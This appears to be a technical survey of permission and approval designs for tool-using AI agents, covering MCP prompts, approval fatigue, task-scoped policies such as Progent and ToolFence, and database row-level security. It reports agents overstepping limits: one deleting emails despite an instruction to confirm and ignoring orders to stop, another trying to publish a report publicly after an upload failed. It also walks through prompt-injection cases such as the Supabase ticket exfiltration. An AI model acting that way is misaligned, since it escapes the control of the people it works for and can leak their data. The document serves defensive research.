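MCP requires the client to show which server is requesting information and to offer clear ways to decline or cancel. It also recommends making clear what information is requested and why. Developers decide what else to show, and they often show too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. Some request approval for an action without giving any context.

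*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces some of the resulting harm in 290 incident reports. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

Even a complete description of a call may not tell the user enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user needs may not be part of the action itself. To judge a second $40 refund on the coat, Maya needs to see the earlier refund and the price, so the sample message above includes both.

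The server should take these facts from its own records. If the model wrote the explanation, text from an injected complaint could end up in the prompt. The prompt should also show whether Maya can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

### Approval fatigue

People stop reading permission prompts if they see too many, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic measured it with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks with an agent. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

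The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, with an automated check. But its data on real use show a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 62% have at some point turned prompts off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. The 97% alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they have something to judge.

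Other studies found similar habits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents. Thirteen clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had switched on automatic approval. A record of past approvals is therefore poor evidence of what a user wants to allow in the future.

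Clearer prompts may help, but they don't solve the problem. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, each described in ordinary words. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked these seven 59.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third should have been refused. A single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones is probably much easier to miss.

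Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action individually. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came up. Letting people set rules therefore doesn't ensure that they will prohibit anything. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison between the groups.

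Narrower approvals may work better. *Options, Not Clicks* tested Conleash, a system that offers approvals limited to certain tools and arguments. Conleash users chose a limited approval 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. With such an option, Maya might let the agent read one customer's orders instead of approving each order separately or allowing access to all of them.

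Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each call, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study. Human reviewers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The check runs at the same point as a permission check and can refuse a call, but its decision is a model's prediction and can be wrong. Anthropic therefore applies users' written rules first, except for "allow" rules so broad that they would let commands skip the check. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

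### When approval is a real condition

A permission check can include approval as a condition. The server or gateway then allows a request only if the rules permit it and, where they require approval, someone entitled to give it has approved that exact request. It must also check that nobody has already used the approval.

If only the agent's instructions call for approval, the agent can still act without it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" on an email inbox. The agent began deleting messages anyway and didn't stop when the researcher told it to. No software required the researcher's approval before the agent could delete messages.

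The approver also needs the right to make the decision. A prompt in the middle of a call goes to the client's user. If the agent requests a $400 refund, Maya sees the prompt, but she can't raise her own limit by accepting it. The shop's server has to refuse the request or hold it until a supervisor approves it on a separate page. No approval should let the agent read card numbers, so the shop doesn't need to show a prompt for that.

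Asking Maya to confirm a refund within her limit adds no authority, but she may catch a bad refund that the rules allow. For example, the shop's table would allow an injected $40 refund on order 1050. If the confirmation prompt names the order and the customer, Maya may notice that it isn't order 1042, the one she's working on. She's less likely to notice if she has already confirmed fifty refunds that day. The shop could instead require confirmation only when the order doesn't match the complaint she has open, which its server can check if it has access to the complaint records.

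A refusal must also have a lasting effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what a refusal means if the agent can find another way. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked the attempt. If Maya declines a $40 refund, the agent might try $35, and a server that treats this as a new request will prompt her again. The shop can prevent this by recording her refusal against the order and rejecting further refund requests for it until she reopens the matter herself.

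## Permissions fitted to a single task

A standing policy has to cover every task an agent may get, so it allows more than any one task needs. The shop's rules, for example, allow a $40 refund on order 1050 because a clerk might need to make it, but Maya's agent's only task this morning is the complaint about the coat in order 1042. Many systems allow even more. According to *PRISM* (2026), a study of how to trim agents' privileges, mainstream implementations grant access to every tool on the connected servers once, for the whole session.

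A permission derived from the current task would close this gap. It would supply the intersection rule's T, the set of requests that the task needs. *Contextual Agent Security* argues that hand-written policies and confirmation prompts were good enough for phone apps and networks because those systems did a limited range of things. A general assistant takes on too many kinds of task for people to write a policy for each.

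### What a correct task permission prevents

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested task permissions that people had prepared in advance. The experiment used 128 scenarios with files, calendars, mail and payments, each with a list of the actions and resources that the task needed. In one illustration, a user asks for a summary of `report.txt`, and while doing the task the agent reads text instructing it to delete the file.

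Five small models read such injected text and chose their next call. The testbed then submitted each call four times, once with a broad credential and once with each of three forms of task permission. Any difference in outcome therefore came from the permissions, not from the model choosing a different call.

With the broad credential, the service carried out a harmful call in 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model. With task permissions, it carried out no harmful calls and refused no call that the task allowed. The models were just as misled as before, but the service refused all 2,054 calls they chose outside their tasks. This result is unsurprising because the attacks aimed at actions or resources outside the task. It shows that a correct list of permissions can block such attacks, but writing one for every request remains a problem.

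### A policy drafted by a language model

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give this job to a language model. Their system, also called Progent, sits between the agent and its tools. In the current version, from May 2026, a model reads the user's request and the list of tools and drafts a policy before the agent does anything. For the coat, the draft might look like this in simplified notation:

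```
allow search_orders when { order == "1042" }
allow issue_refund  when { order == "1042" and 0 < amount and amount <= 100 }
```

Ordinary software then compares each call with these rules. If the agent tries to refund order 1050, no rule matches, so Progent refuses the call, tells the agent why, and repeats the user's request so that the agent can continue the task. As in Cedar, a `forbid` rule overrides an `allow` rule.

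A company can add fixed rules for all tasks, which Progent applies before the task policy. No task policy can override a fixed prohibition. But Progent also allows any call that matches a fixed `allow` rule, without checking the task policy. If the shop added its standing permission for refunds up to $100 as a fixed rule, the agent could refund order 1050 again. The shop should add only its prohibitions as fixed rules, or run its standing policy as a separate check and require both checks to allow a call.

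The first draft of the policy can't account for what the agent learns as it works. Once `search_orders` has returned the coat's price, for example, the limit should drop from $100 to $60. Progent therefore considers an update after each tool call, in two stages. A model first decides whether the call could make an update necessary, without seeing what the tool returned. If it could, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Injected text in the result can influence the proposal, so Progent checks the new policy before using it.

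### Monotonic confinement

Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. Lowering the refund limit to $60 is a narrowing. Lowering it to $60 while adding order 1050 is an expansion, even though the limit fell, because the new policy allows a call that the old one refused.

Progent makes this comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a tool name and arguments that P′ allows and P does not. If none exist, the update is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update has to wait for approval. Between approvals, the policies therefore satisfy

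A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ A(P₃) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, which means the set of calls the agent may make can shrink but cannot grow without explicit approval.

Their example begins with a user who asks an agent to do what an email from Alice, titled "TODOs for the week", says.

| What happens | Effect on the policy | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Allows only a search for that email | First draft |
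| The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Adds reading emails, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack | Expansion, needs approval |
| The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice` | Limits posts to `alice` | Narrowing, automatic |
| One of the recent emails contains an injected request to forward the inbox to an outsider | None, or the misled model proposes to add sending email | The addition would be an expansion, which the approver can refuse |
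| The agent tries to send the inbox to the outsider | None | Progent blocks the call |
| The agent posts the summary to `alice` | None | Progent allows the call |

The solver cannot distinguish the second row from the fourth. In both, text in an email leads the model to request new tools, and only the approver can see that one request serves the user and the other doesn't. The second row also needs closer review than it would probably get, because it lets the agent post to anyone on Slack for one step. If somebody had tampered with the account lookup, the next update could have limited posts to the attacker instead of to `alice`. Progent would have applied that update without approval, because it also narrows the agent's permissions.

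### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with 27 attacker's goals by planting instructions in the data the agent reads. Programs check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten kinds of agent and more routes of attack, including the agent's stored memory. Its tasks are much shorter, with an average of one step and three tools per task, compared with about 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo (Li, Wen and colleagues, *AgentDyn*, 2026).

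With GPT-4o as both the agent and the drafter, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as without it. To simulate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, so the solver's result had no effect in these runs, and both reductions measure how well the model drafts policies, not what monotonic confinement adds.

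A comparison of approval settings on AgentDojo comes closer to that:

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First draft only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates, with every expansion refused | Slightly lower |
| A person reviews the first draft and every expansion | 0% |

The first draft alone accounts for nearly all the improvement. The 0% figure depends on a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never let the agent send money to just anyone. Given how people treat approval prompts, the row where the reviewer approves every expansion may be closer to ordinary use.

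Only 6% of updates were expansions, which would spare users most prompts. That share could be much higher elsewhere, because the researchers let the agents use harmless read-only tools throughout, so many new steps needed no approval. AgentDojo's tasks are also predictable. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan mid-task.

Their benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks that all require this, with 33 tools and seven steps on average. The agent must also follow some instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's request to log in. Progent completed far fewer tasks on this benchmark, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for so many tools. They published in February 2026, before Progent's current version, but the solver in that version compares two drafts of the rules and doesn't make them easier to write.

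Progent isn't designed to stop every attack. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent toward a different but genuine hotel, because the task permits booking a hotel. Progent also doesn't address attacks that change only what the agent tells the user. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of the tools the task needed. Rules written by hand with knowledge of the right tools reduced attack success on ASB to 0%.

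### Where an argument comes from

A policy that permits the right tool can still allow a payment to the wrong account. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, and injected text supplies a different account. The intended call and the altered one use the same tool and amount. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses this by recording where each sensitive argument must come from.

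Before the agent reads any outside content, a model turns the user's request into capabilities. Each specifies a tool, the source of its arguments and how many times the agent may use it. A capability can require an argument to match a value in the request or to appear in the result of a particular earlier call. Arguments that carry no authority, such as the wording of a message, are unrestricted. For the coat, a capability could allow one refund, with the order number from Maya's request and the amount from the price `search_orders` returned. This would block a refund on order 1050 and a second refund on the coat. Progent's rules on arguments would allow that second refund unless the model tightened them after the first.

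The source must be trustworthy as well as correct. The shop's order record is a good source for the refund amount, but if the capability named the customer's complaint instead, the customer could choose the amount.

The initial capabilities may not cover a step that the task turns out to need. ToolFence then calls a separate model, which can add the missing capability without asking the user. The agent's permissions can therefore grow during the task, and an attacker may try to manipulate the model that decides whether to expand them.

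With Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence produced these results:

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Success without ToolFence | Success with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in data | 21.2% | 0% |
| ASB | Instructions in data and memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in MCP tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% |

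Without attacks, the agent completed 64.3% of AgentDojo tasks, down from 66.3%. ToolFence and Progent were tested with different models and attacks, so these figures don't show which is better. Two other defenses in the comparison also scored 0% on AgentDojo, so the harder benchmarks are more informative.

Li and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3.3 on ASB, removing one part at a time. Removing the checks on where arguments come from raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the model that adds capabilities barely changed attack success, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

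Long attacks remain a serious weakness, succeeding 20.1% to 38.3% of the time depending on the model. An attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful step looks necessary to the work, and the reviewing model may then grant too much permission. ToolFence also failed in an AgentDojo task where the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". It allowed the payment because the account number came from the request.

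### A model that describes the call

Progent and ToolFence have a model write permissions for the task. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, keep one fixed policy for all tasks and have a model describe each call in terms that the policy can use. The model answers five questions by choosing from set values:

- Does the user want an action or only a conversation?
- Is the request clear?
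- Is the action risky?
- Does the tool serve the request?
- Do the arguments fit the request?

The policy has six rules that refuse a call and two that allow one, and it refuses any call that no rule matches. It refuses every call whose arguments don't fit the request. If Maya asks for a refund on order 1042 and the agent tries order 1050, the model's answer should be that the tool is right but the arguments are wrong. The shop doesn't need to foresee the task, and its log can show which answer led to the refusal.

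In 7,545 attack cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, MetaPermit reduced attack success from 26.49% to 0% with Qwen3-235B as the agent. The share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 62.37% to 50.13%. Completion fell most on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, such as shopping, where it dropped from 45.11% to 9.33%, low enough that a company would probably switch the system off.

Ma and colleagues also gave the model 95 malicious calls directly, along with injected text written with knowledge of the policy. MetaPermit allowed none of the calls. The injected text changed the answer about risk most often, in 16.8% of calls. The first two answers also changed, in 2.1% and 1.1% of calls, although the paper says content from tools can't affect them because they depend only on the user's request. Random variation may explain some of these changes, but a single model gives all five answers and sees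 the tool results while doing so. Using separate model calls for the first two questions would be safer.

The answers vary even without an attack. The researchers submitted 50 requests 20 times each. MetaPermit reached the same decision all 20 times for 42% of them, compared with 32% when the same model answered only "allow" or "deny". So the fixed policy helps, but the outcome for more than half the requests could still depend on the run. Ma and colleagues describe their guarantee as "architectural rather than semantic", meaning that the same five answers always lead to the same decision, but nothing ensures that the answers are correct.

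### Whether trust has only moved

All three systems use a language model to protect another language model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this circular because, if the model being controlled also writes its own policy, a manipulated prompt could give it more authority. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) similarly argued that Progent still depended on a model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results, and that injected text might loosen its model-written policy. They examined an earlier version, which lacked the solver. The current version can still propose a looser policy but can't apply it without approval.

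The systems divide the work as follows:

| System | What a model decides | What ordinary software enforces | What can add permissions during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The rules and their updates | Every call must match the rules, and expansions wait for approval | A person or an automatic setting |
| ToolFence | The capabilities | The tool, the sources of its arguments and the number of uses | A second model |
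| MetaPermit | Five answers about each call | One fixed policy | Nothing, but the model judges each call afresh |

The guarantees in the third column hold however badly injected text has misled the agent, but they don't ensure that the model's part is right. If Progent's first draft of the policy allowed `issue_refund` with any arguments, every later policy on refunds would count as a narrowing, so monotonic confinement would hold even while the agent refunded order 1050.

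Progent and ToolFence shift trust from the agent's model to the model that drafts the permissions, which is safer. The agent's model has to resist injected text at every step of a task, while the drafting model does its main work once, before any such text should have reached it. This advantage disappears if Maya pastes the customer's complaint into her request, because the drafter then reads the customer's words as hers. Tool descriptions can also carry injected text to the drafter. Progent's drafter treats them as trusted, whereas ToolFence's works from a list that the operator has reviewed.

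Who approves changes to the permissions matters as much as the first draft of them. Automatically approving every request for more access gives control back to the model, while automatically refusing them all leaves some tasks unfinished. A person can do better only if the requests are rare and clear enough to judge.

Attack success rates don't show how wide a draft is, because an attack may fail just because the agent ignored it. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, therefore ask a defense about calls that the agent never made. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to raise a standing rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. Ajar asks whether the defense would also have let it redirect another standing payment to a stranger. Each unneeded call has a weight, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment, and the score is

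leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls offered

Suppose Ajar offers just one read and one payment. A defense that blocks the read and allows the payment has a leakage of 27/28, or 96%, even though it blocks half the calls. A second score measures how many necessary calls the defense allows, so that blocking everything doesn't look like success.

Sharma and colleagues tested five defenses on AgentDojo, including Progent and the automatic mode of Claude Code, and found large differences in leakage. Two defenses with almost the same leakage differed by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished. Leakage also changed when a different model made the decisions, and when the researchers repeated the same questions. A company that changes the model that drafts its permissions would therefore have to test them again.

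### Use in companies

The evidence for Progent, ToolFence and MetaPermit comes from benchmarks, and none of the papers describes a company using its system in daily work. Shi and colleagues did connect Progent to existing agent software, including LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and attacks succeeded around 1% of the time on an MCP version of AgentDojo. According to Ma and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex, like Claude Code, combines coarse permission rules with a model's judgment of individual actions.

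Companies could start with a simpler option described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a template that people approve in advance for a common kind of task. The shop's template for complaints could allow the agent to read one order and refund it once, up to $100 or the price paid, whichever is smaller. When Maya opens the complaint about the coat, the support software fills in order 1042 from its own records, so no model writes the policy and customers can't change it.

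*PRISM* finds such templates by experiment. It takes tools away from an agent, observes which tasks still succeed, and groups tasks that need similar tools into roles. A separate model then picks the role from the description of a new task. This cut the damage a misled agent could do to 15.9% of what it could do with all tools, and the agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. A ready-made role would suit complaints about a single order. But if Maya asks the agent why so many coats are returned, no template may fit, and the shop would have to use a drafted policy or fall back on the standing one.

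## Enforcement at the database

Scopes, gateway rules and task permissions all determine whether a tool call is allowed. If it is, the MCP server turns the call into a database query and sends it under the server's own account. The server's code and its account's database permissions therefore determine which rows it reads, even when the agent's permission to call `search_orders` is limited to order 1042.

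### From the tool call to the table

Suppose Maya asks what the customer paid for order 1042. The agent calls `search_orders`, and the server sends the database this query:

```sql
SELECT order_id, item, price, paid_on
FROM orders
WHERE order_id = '1042' AND region = 'north';
```

The server takes the region from Maya's access token. The token itself goes no further. A server usually logs in to the database with a user name and password from its settings, then sends every clerk's queries over that connection. The principal changes on the way:

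| System | What it receives | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| Host and client | Maya's question and the model's tool call | Maya |
| Gateway | The tool call and the access token | Maya, with `support-agent` acting for her |
| MCP server | The tool call and the access token | Maya, with `support-agent` acting for her |
| Database | The SQL query | `shop_service`, the server's account |

If a programmer forgets the condition on the region, the database returns orders from anywhere, because `shop_service` may read them all.

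*MAP* (Ma, Dai et al., 2026) distinguishes the database principal, the account on the connection, from the execution principal, the server process that sends the query. The two match if each server has its own account with only the rights it needs. If servers share an account, the database can't tell their queries apart.

### Where a check can sit

A company can check the request at several points between the agent and the table:

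| Place | Information available there | What a check there can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The user, the conversation and the tool call | Calls by its own agent | Calls from any other program |
| Gateway | The token, the tool and its arguments | Calls that pass through it | Queries that the server writes itself |
| Server code | The token, the call and the query | Any query, if the code works correctly | Queries sent because of a bug or a break-in |
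| Database proxy | The query and the database account | Any query sent through it | Who asked, if several programs share the account |
| Database | The query, the account and the data | Any operation, column or row | Who asked, if several programs share the account |
| Operating system | The process, its files and its connections | A process's access to the database | What the query does |

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes the host application as the place where MCP enforces policy. The host intercepts a tool call and asks for approval before forwarding it. This helps against a misled agent, but the server still has to handle calls from outside that host.

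The operating system could confine the server, but often nobody has set it up to do so. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that MCP servers typically run directly on the user's machine with little or no isolation. Of the 2,562 applications scanned, 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system functions such as starting other programs.

### A tool list that only the client enforced

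*Copilot Studio* (Gomez, 2026) reports a check in the wrong place in Gomez's own software. The software was a conference demonstration with three agents and one MCP server, built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. The server had eight tools. Copilot Studio let the sales agent use four, the finance agent two and the inventory agent the other two. The finance agent couldn't call `get_inventory`, even under prompt injection, because Copilot Studio didn't include that tool in the agent's list.

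Gomez then looked in the server's code for a matching check and found no authentication. The server answered every caller, and the connector from Copilot Studio had no credential to send. During the demonstration, a tunnel exposed the server to the internet without a login, so anyone with the address could have called all eight tools.

Copilot Studio had worked as documented, and Gomez calls the mistake the author's own. The tool list limited the agents' requests but did not restrict which requests the server would answer. Gomez therefore recommends checking who enforces any such list when the caller isn't the agent. The gap did no harm in the demonstration, which used sample data, but many public MCP servers also lack authentication.

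A login would have kept strangers out but wouldn't have separated the three agents. To do that, the server also needs to identify which agent is calling and check which tools that agent may use.

### Narrow tools and general queries

Limiting a query is easiest when the server's own code writes it. `search_orders` puts an order number into a fixed query, so the model can look up a different order but can't retrieve card numbers. With `run_sql`, the model writes the whole query, which makes it harder to limit.

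General tools also make tool lists less useful. Gomez considered replacing the eight tools with Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, which has seven generic ones. An agent that may use its `read_records` tool can read every kind of record the server exposes, so a tool list can't allow access to inventory while blocking credit profiles. In another Microsoft server, Gomez found that listing and deleting used the same tool name, so a rule based on the name can't tell them apart, which is also the problem with `run_sql`.

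Some servers accept free-form SQL but use a filter meant to block changes to data. AWS's MCP server for PostgreSQL had such a filter. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed that its list of forbidden inputs was incomplete, so crafted SQL could change data through a server meant to be read-only. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.1.7. AWS describes a dedicated database account with minimal privileges as the strongest control, because the account's limits still apply to any SQL that gets past the filter.

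Checking that a query starts with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading, isn't enough either, because the query can call a function that does more than read, such as one that interrupts another user's work. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an advisory on another database server for MCP, warns against relying on the first word and recommends fine-grained permissions in the database.

A drawback of narrow tools is that somebody has to program each one. If Maya asks why customers return so many coats, the agent may not be able to answer with `search_orders`, but it could with `run_sql`. The shop could make all changes through narrow tools and keep `run_sql` for reading, under an account that can only read. Microsoft's server supports a similar mixture. It can offer a stored procedure (a small program kept in the database) as a named tool, and it applies access rules for each kind of record and field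 to all its tools.

### Accounts, columns and views

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) defines a database permission as a triple (t, c, o), which lets a role apply operation o to column c of table t. This fits part of the shop's policy well, since Maya's agent may read the contact columns of the customer table but not the card number column, and may not delete anything.

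In PostgreSQL, the shop could create an account for agents that help clerks in the northern region:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_north LOGIN;

GRANT SELECT ON orders TO support_north;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, name, email, region)
  ON customers TO support_north;
```

A new account has no rights to these tables until somebody grants them. This account is not allowed to read card numbers, so the database refuses `SELECT * FROM customers`. A rule that blocks queries containing the text `card_number` would let that query through.

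The shop can also grant access to a view, a stored query that other queries can use like a table. For example, a view could show the total refunded on each order without revealing the individual refund records or the clerks' notes on them. By default, though, PostgreSQL reads the tables behind a view with the rights of the view's owner. If the owner can see every region, the view might show every region too, unless the shop adds a condition or configures the view to use the reader's rights.

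### Row-level security

Column grants don't limit Maya to her region. Row-level security does this by attaching a condition to the table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY north_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO support_north
  USING (region = 'north');

CREATE POLICY north_customers ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO support_north
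  USING (region = 'north');
```

According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database tests this condition on each row before it applies conditions from the query, apart from some functions known not to leak information. The model can therefore write any query it likes without widening the set of rows. These are some results for `run_sql` under `support_north`:

| The query asks for | Result |
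|---|---|
| Order 1042, from the north | The order |
| Order 2077, from another region | No rows |
| The names and emails of all customers | Northern customers only |
| Every column of the customer table | An error |
| Deletion of order 1042 | An error |

The second and third results could mislead the agent. The database omits the hidden rows without returning an error, so the agent might tell Maya that order 2077 doesn't exist, or give the number of northern customers as the company's total. The tool's description should state that it returns records from only one region.

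If row-level security is on but no policy applies, the account sees no rows. When several policies apply, the database combines them much as Cedar combines its rules. With p₁, p₂ and so on for the ordinary policies, and r₁, r₂ and so on for those marked restrictive, a row is visible if

(p₁ or p₂ or …) and r₁ and r₂ and …

A restrictive policy could, for example, hide orders under legal dispute from everyone in support.

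The server still has to choose the right account. It can keep a connection for each region and use Maya's token to select `support_north`. A bug in this step would expose another region. The model's query can't change the choice, provided `support_north` has no right to switch to another account. Another common design uses one account and stores the clerk's name in a connection setting that the policies read. This works for `search_orders`, because the server writes the query, but it's risky for `run_sql`, because the model's SQL might change the setting.

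### The refund limit in the database

The shop could also write its refund limit as a row policy that adds up earlier refunds before it accepts a new one. But if two $40 refunds on the coat arrived at the same time, neither check would count the other refund, and both would pass. The PostgreSQL documentation warns of such race conditions when a policy looks up other rows or tables.

A function stored in the database can avoid this. The shop gives the refund tool its own account, `refund_tool`, which can't write to the refund table directly and may only run this function. The server passes the order number, the amount and the region from Maya's token. The function then does the following:

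1. It locks the order's row, so a second refund on the same order has to wait.
2. It checks the region and the date of payment.
3. It adds up the refunds already recorded.
4. It records the new refund if the amount is positive and the total stays within $100 and the price paid. Otherwise it fails.

The server pays the customer only after the function succeeds. When the function then processes the second $40 request, it finds the first refund and rejects the request.

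The function runs with its owner's rights, so it can write to a table that `refund_tool` can't write to directly. By default, PostgreSQL lets every account run a new function. The shop has to revoke that default right, or `run_sql` could issue refunds by calling the function from a `SELECT` query that looks read-only.

### How an exempt account removed the protection

In PostgreSQL, superusers, accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute and normally the table's owner are exempt from row-level security. If an MCP server connects through one of these accounts, the shop's row policies have no effect on it.

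Researchers at General Analysis demonstrated the danger in 2025 with the MCP server of Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. In their scenario, a developer asks an agent in the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains an attacker's instructions to the agent. The agent follows them by reading a private table of access tokens and copying its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them. The researchers explained that the agent used the `service_role` credential, which bypasses all row-level security (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*).

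Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, which stays "fully enforced", but acknowledges that the server ran with elevated privileges. Both descriptions can be true, because the enforced rules exempted the server's account. An ordinary customer account couldn't have read the private table if the policies excluded that account, but the customer's text led the agent to read the table.

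Supabase also reports that no customer had suffered a data leak through MCP. It had tried adding warnings to query results that told the model not to follow instructions in the results, and had experimented with models that look for dangerous content. Both reduced the risk but did not remove it.

Read-only mode protects more firmly against changes. According to Supabase, the server in this mode runs SQL as a read-only database user and disables the other tools that make changes. With this setting, the agent in the demonstration could have read the tokens but could not have written them into the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, since a misled agent can expose what it reads.

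Supabase's main advice is never to connect agents directly to production data. Its documentation describes the server as a developer tool that runs with the developer's own permissions, and advises against giving it to customers. Avoiding production data is sensible for someone building an app, who can use invented records. Maya's agent has to read real orders, so the shop needs an account for it that is subject to the shop's row policies.

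### What 254 database servers ask for

Ma and colleagues examined how much database access public MCP servers request. From 10,862 entries in two collections, they identified 272 that use SQL databases and obtained the code for 254 of them. They sorted operations into reading, writing and administration, then compared the access requested in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code.

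The instructions for 207 servers (81.5%) specified a higher class of access than the code used. For 47 servers, they explicitly called for root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of those servers only read and inserted records. One server's instructions called for a superuser account, as a recommendation, to read three tables of metadata. Forty-six servers (18.1%) contained hardcoded credentials, including 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings.

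The 81.5% figure is based on published instructions, and companies may set up their servers more carefully. The comparison also excludes queries that a server receives only while running, which matters for tools like `run_sql`, whose code may contain no command for changing data even if users want the model to write one. But the three classes are coarse, so a server that needs one table but requests permission to read the whole database isn't counted as requesting too much. It's hard to tell which error is larger, but the 31 servers' requests for full control in order to read and insert records are hard to justify.

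### MAP's three classes

To limit such servers without changing them, Ma and colleagues built MAP, short for MCP-Aware Privilege Enforcement. It gives each server process a ceiling, which is the highest class of operation that the process may send to the database:

| Class | SQL commands it adds |
|---|---|
| `READONLY` | `SELECT` |
| `WRITE` | `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` |
| `ADMIN` | `CREATE`, `DROP`, `ALTER`, `TRUNCATE` |

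The classes are in ascending order, and each includes those above it in the table. Let C(m) be the class of an operation m, and P(p) the ceiling of process p. MAP allows p to send m if

C(m) ≤ P(p)

If the shop's order server has the ceiling `READONLY`, MAP lets it read order 1042 but not delete it, even if the server's database account is a superuser. The database then applies its own permissions to whatever MAP lets through, so the server can do only what both its ceiling and its account allow.

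MAP runs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Before a monitored process sends a message to the database, MAP looks up the process's ceiling, finds the SQL in the message and reads its first command word. If the command exceeds the ceiling, the send fails. MAP treats any command word that isn't in the table as `ADMIN`. Because the check runs outside the server, it still works if someone takes over the server's process, provided the kernel remains secure.

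### The tests of MAP

Ma and colleagues tested all eight commands under all three ceilings on MySQL and PostgreSQL, and MAP made the right decision each time. It then correctly classified all 2,000 additional queries, and none of the blocked operations appeared in the databases' logs.

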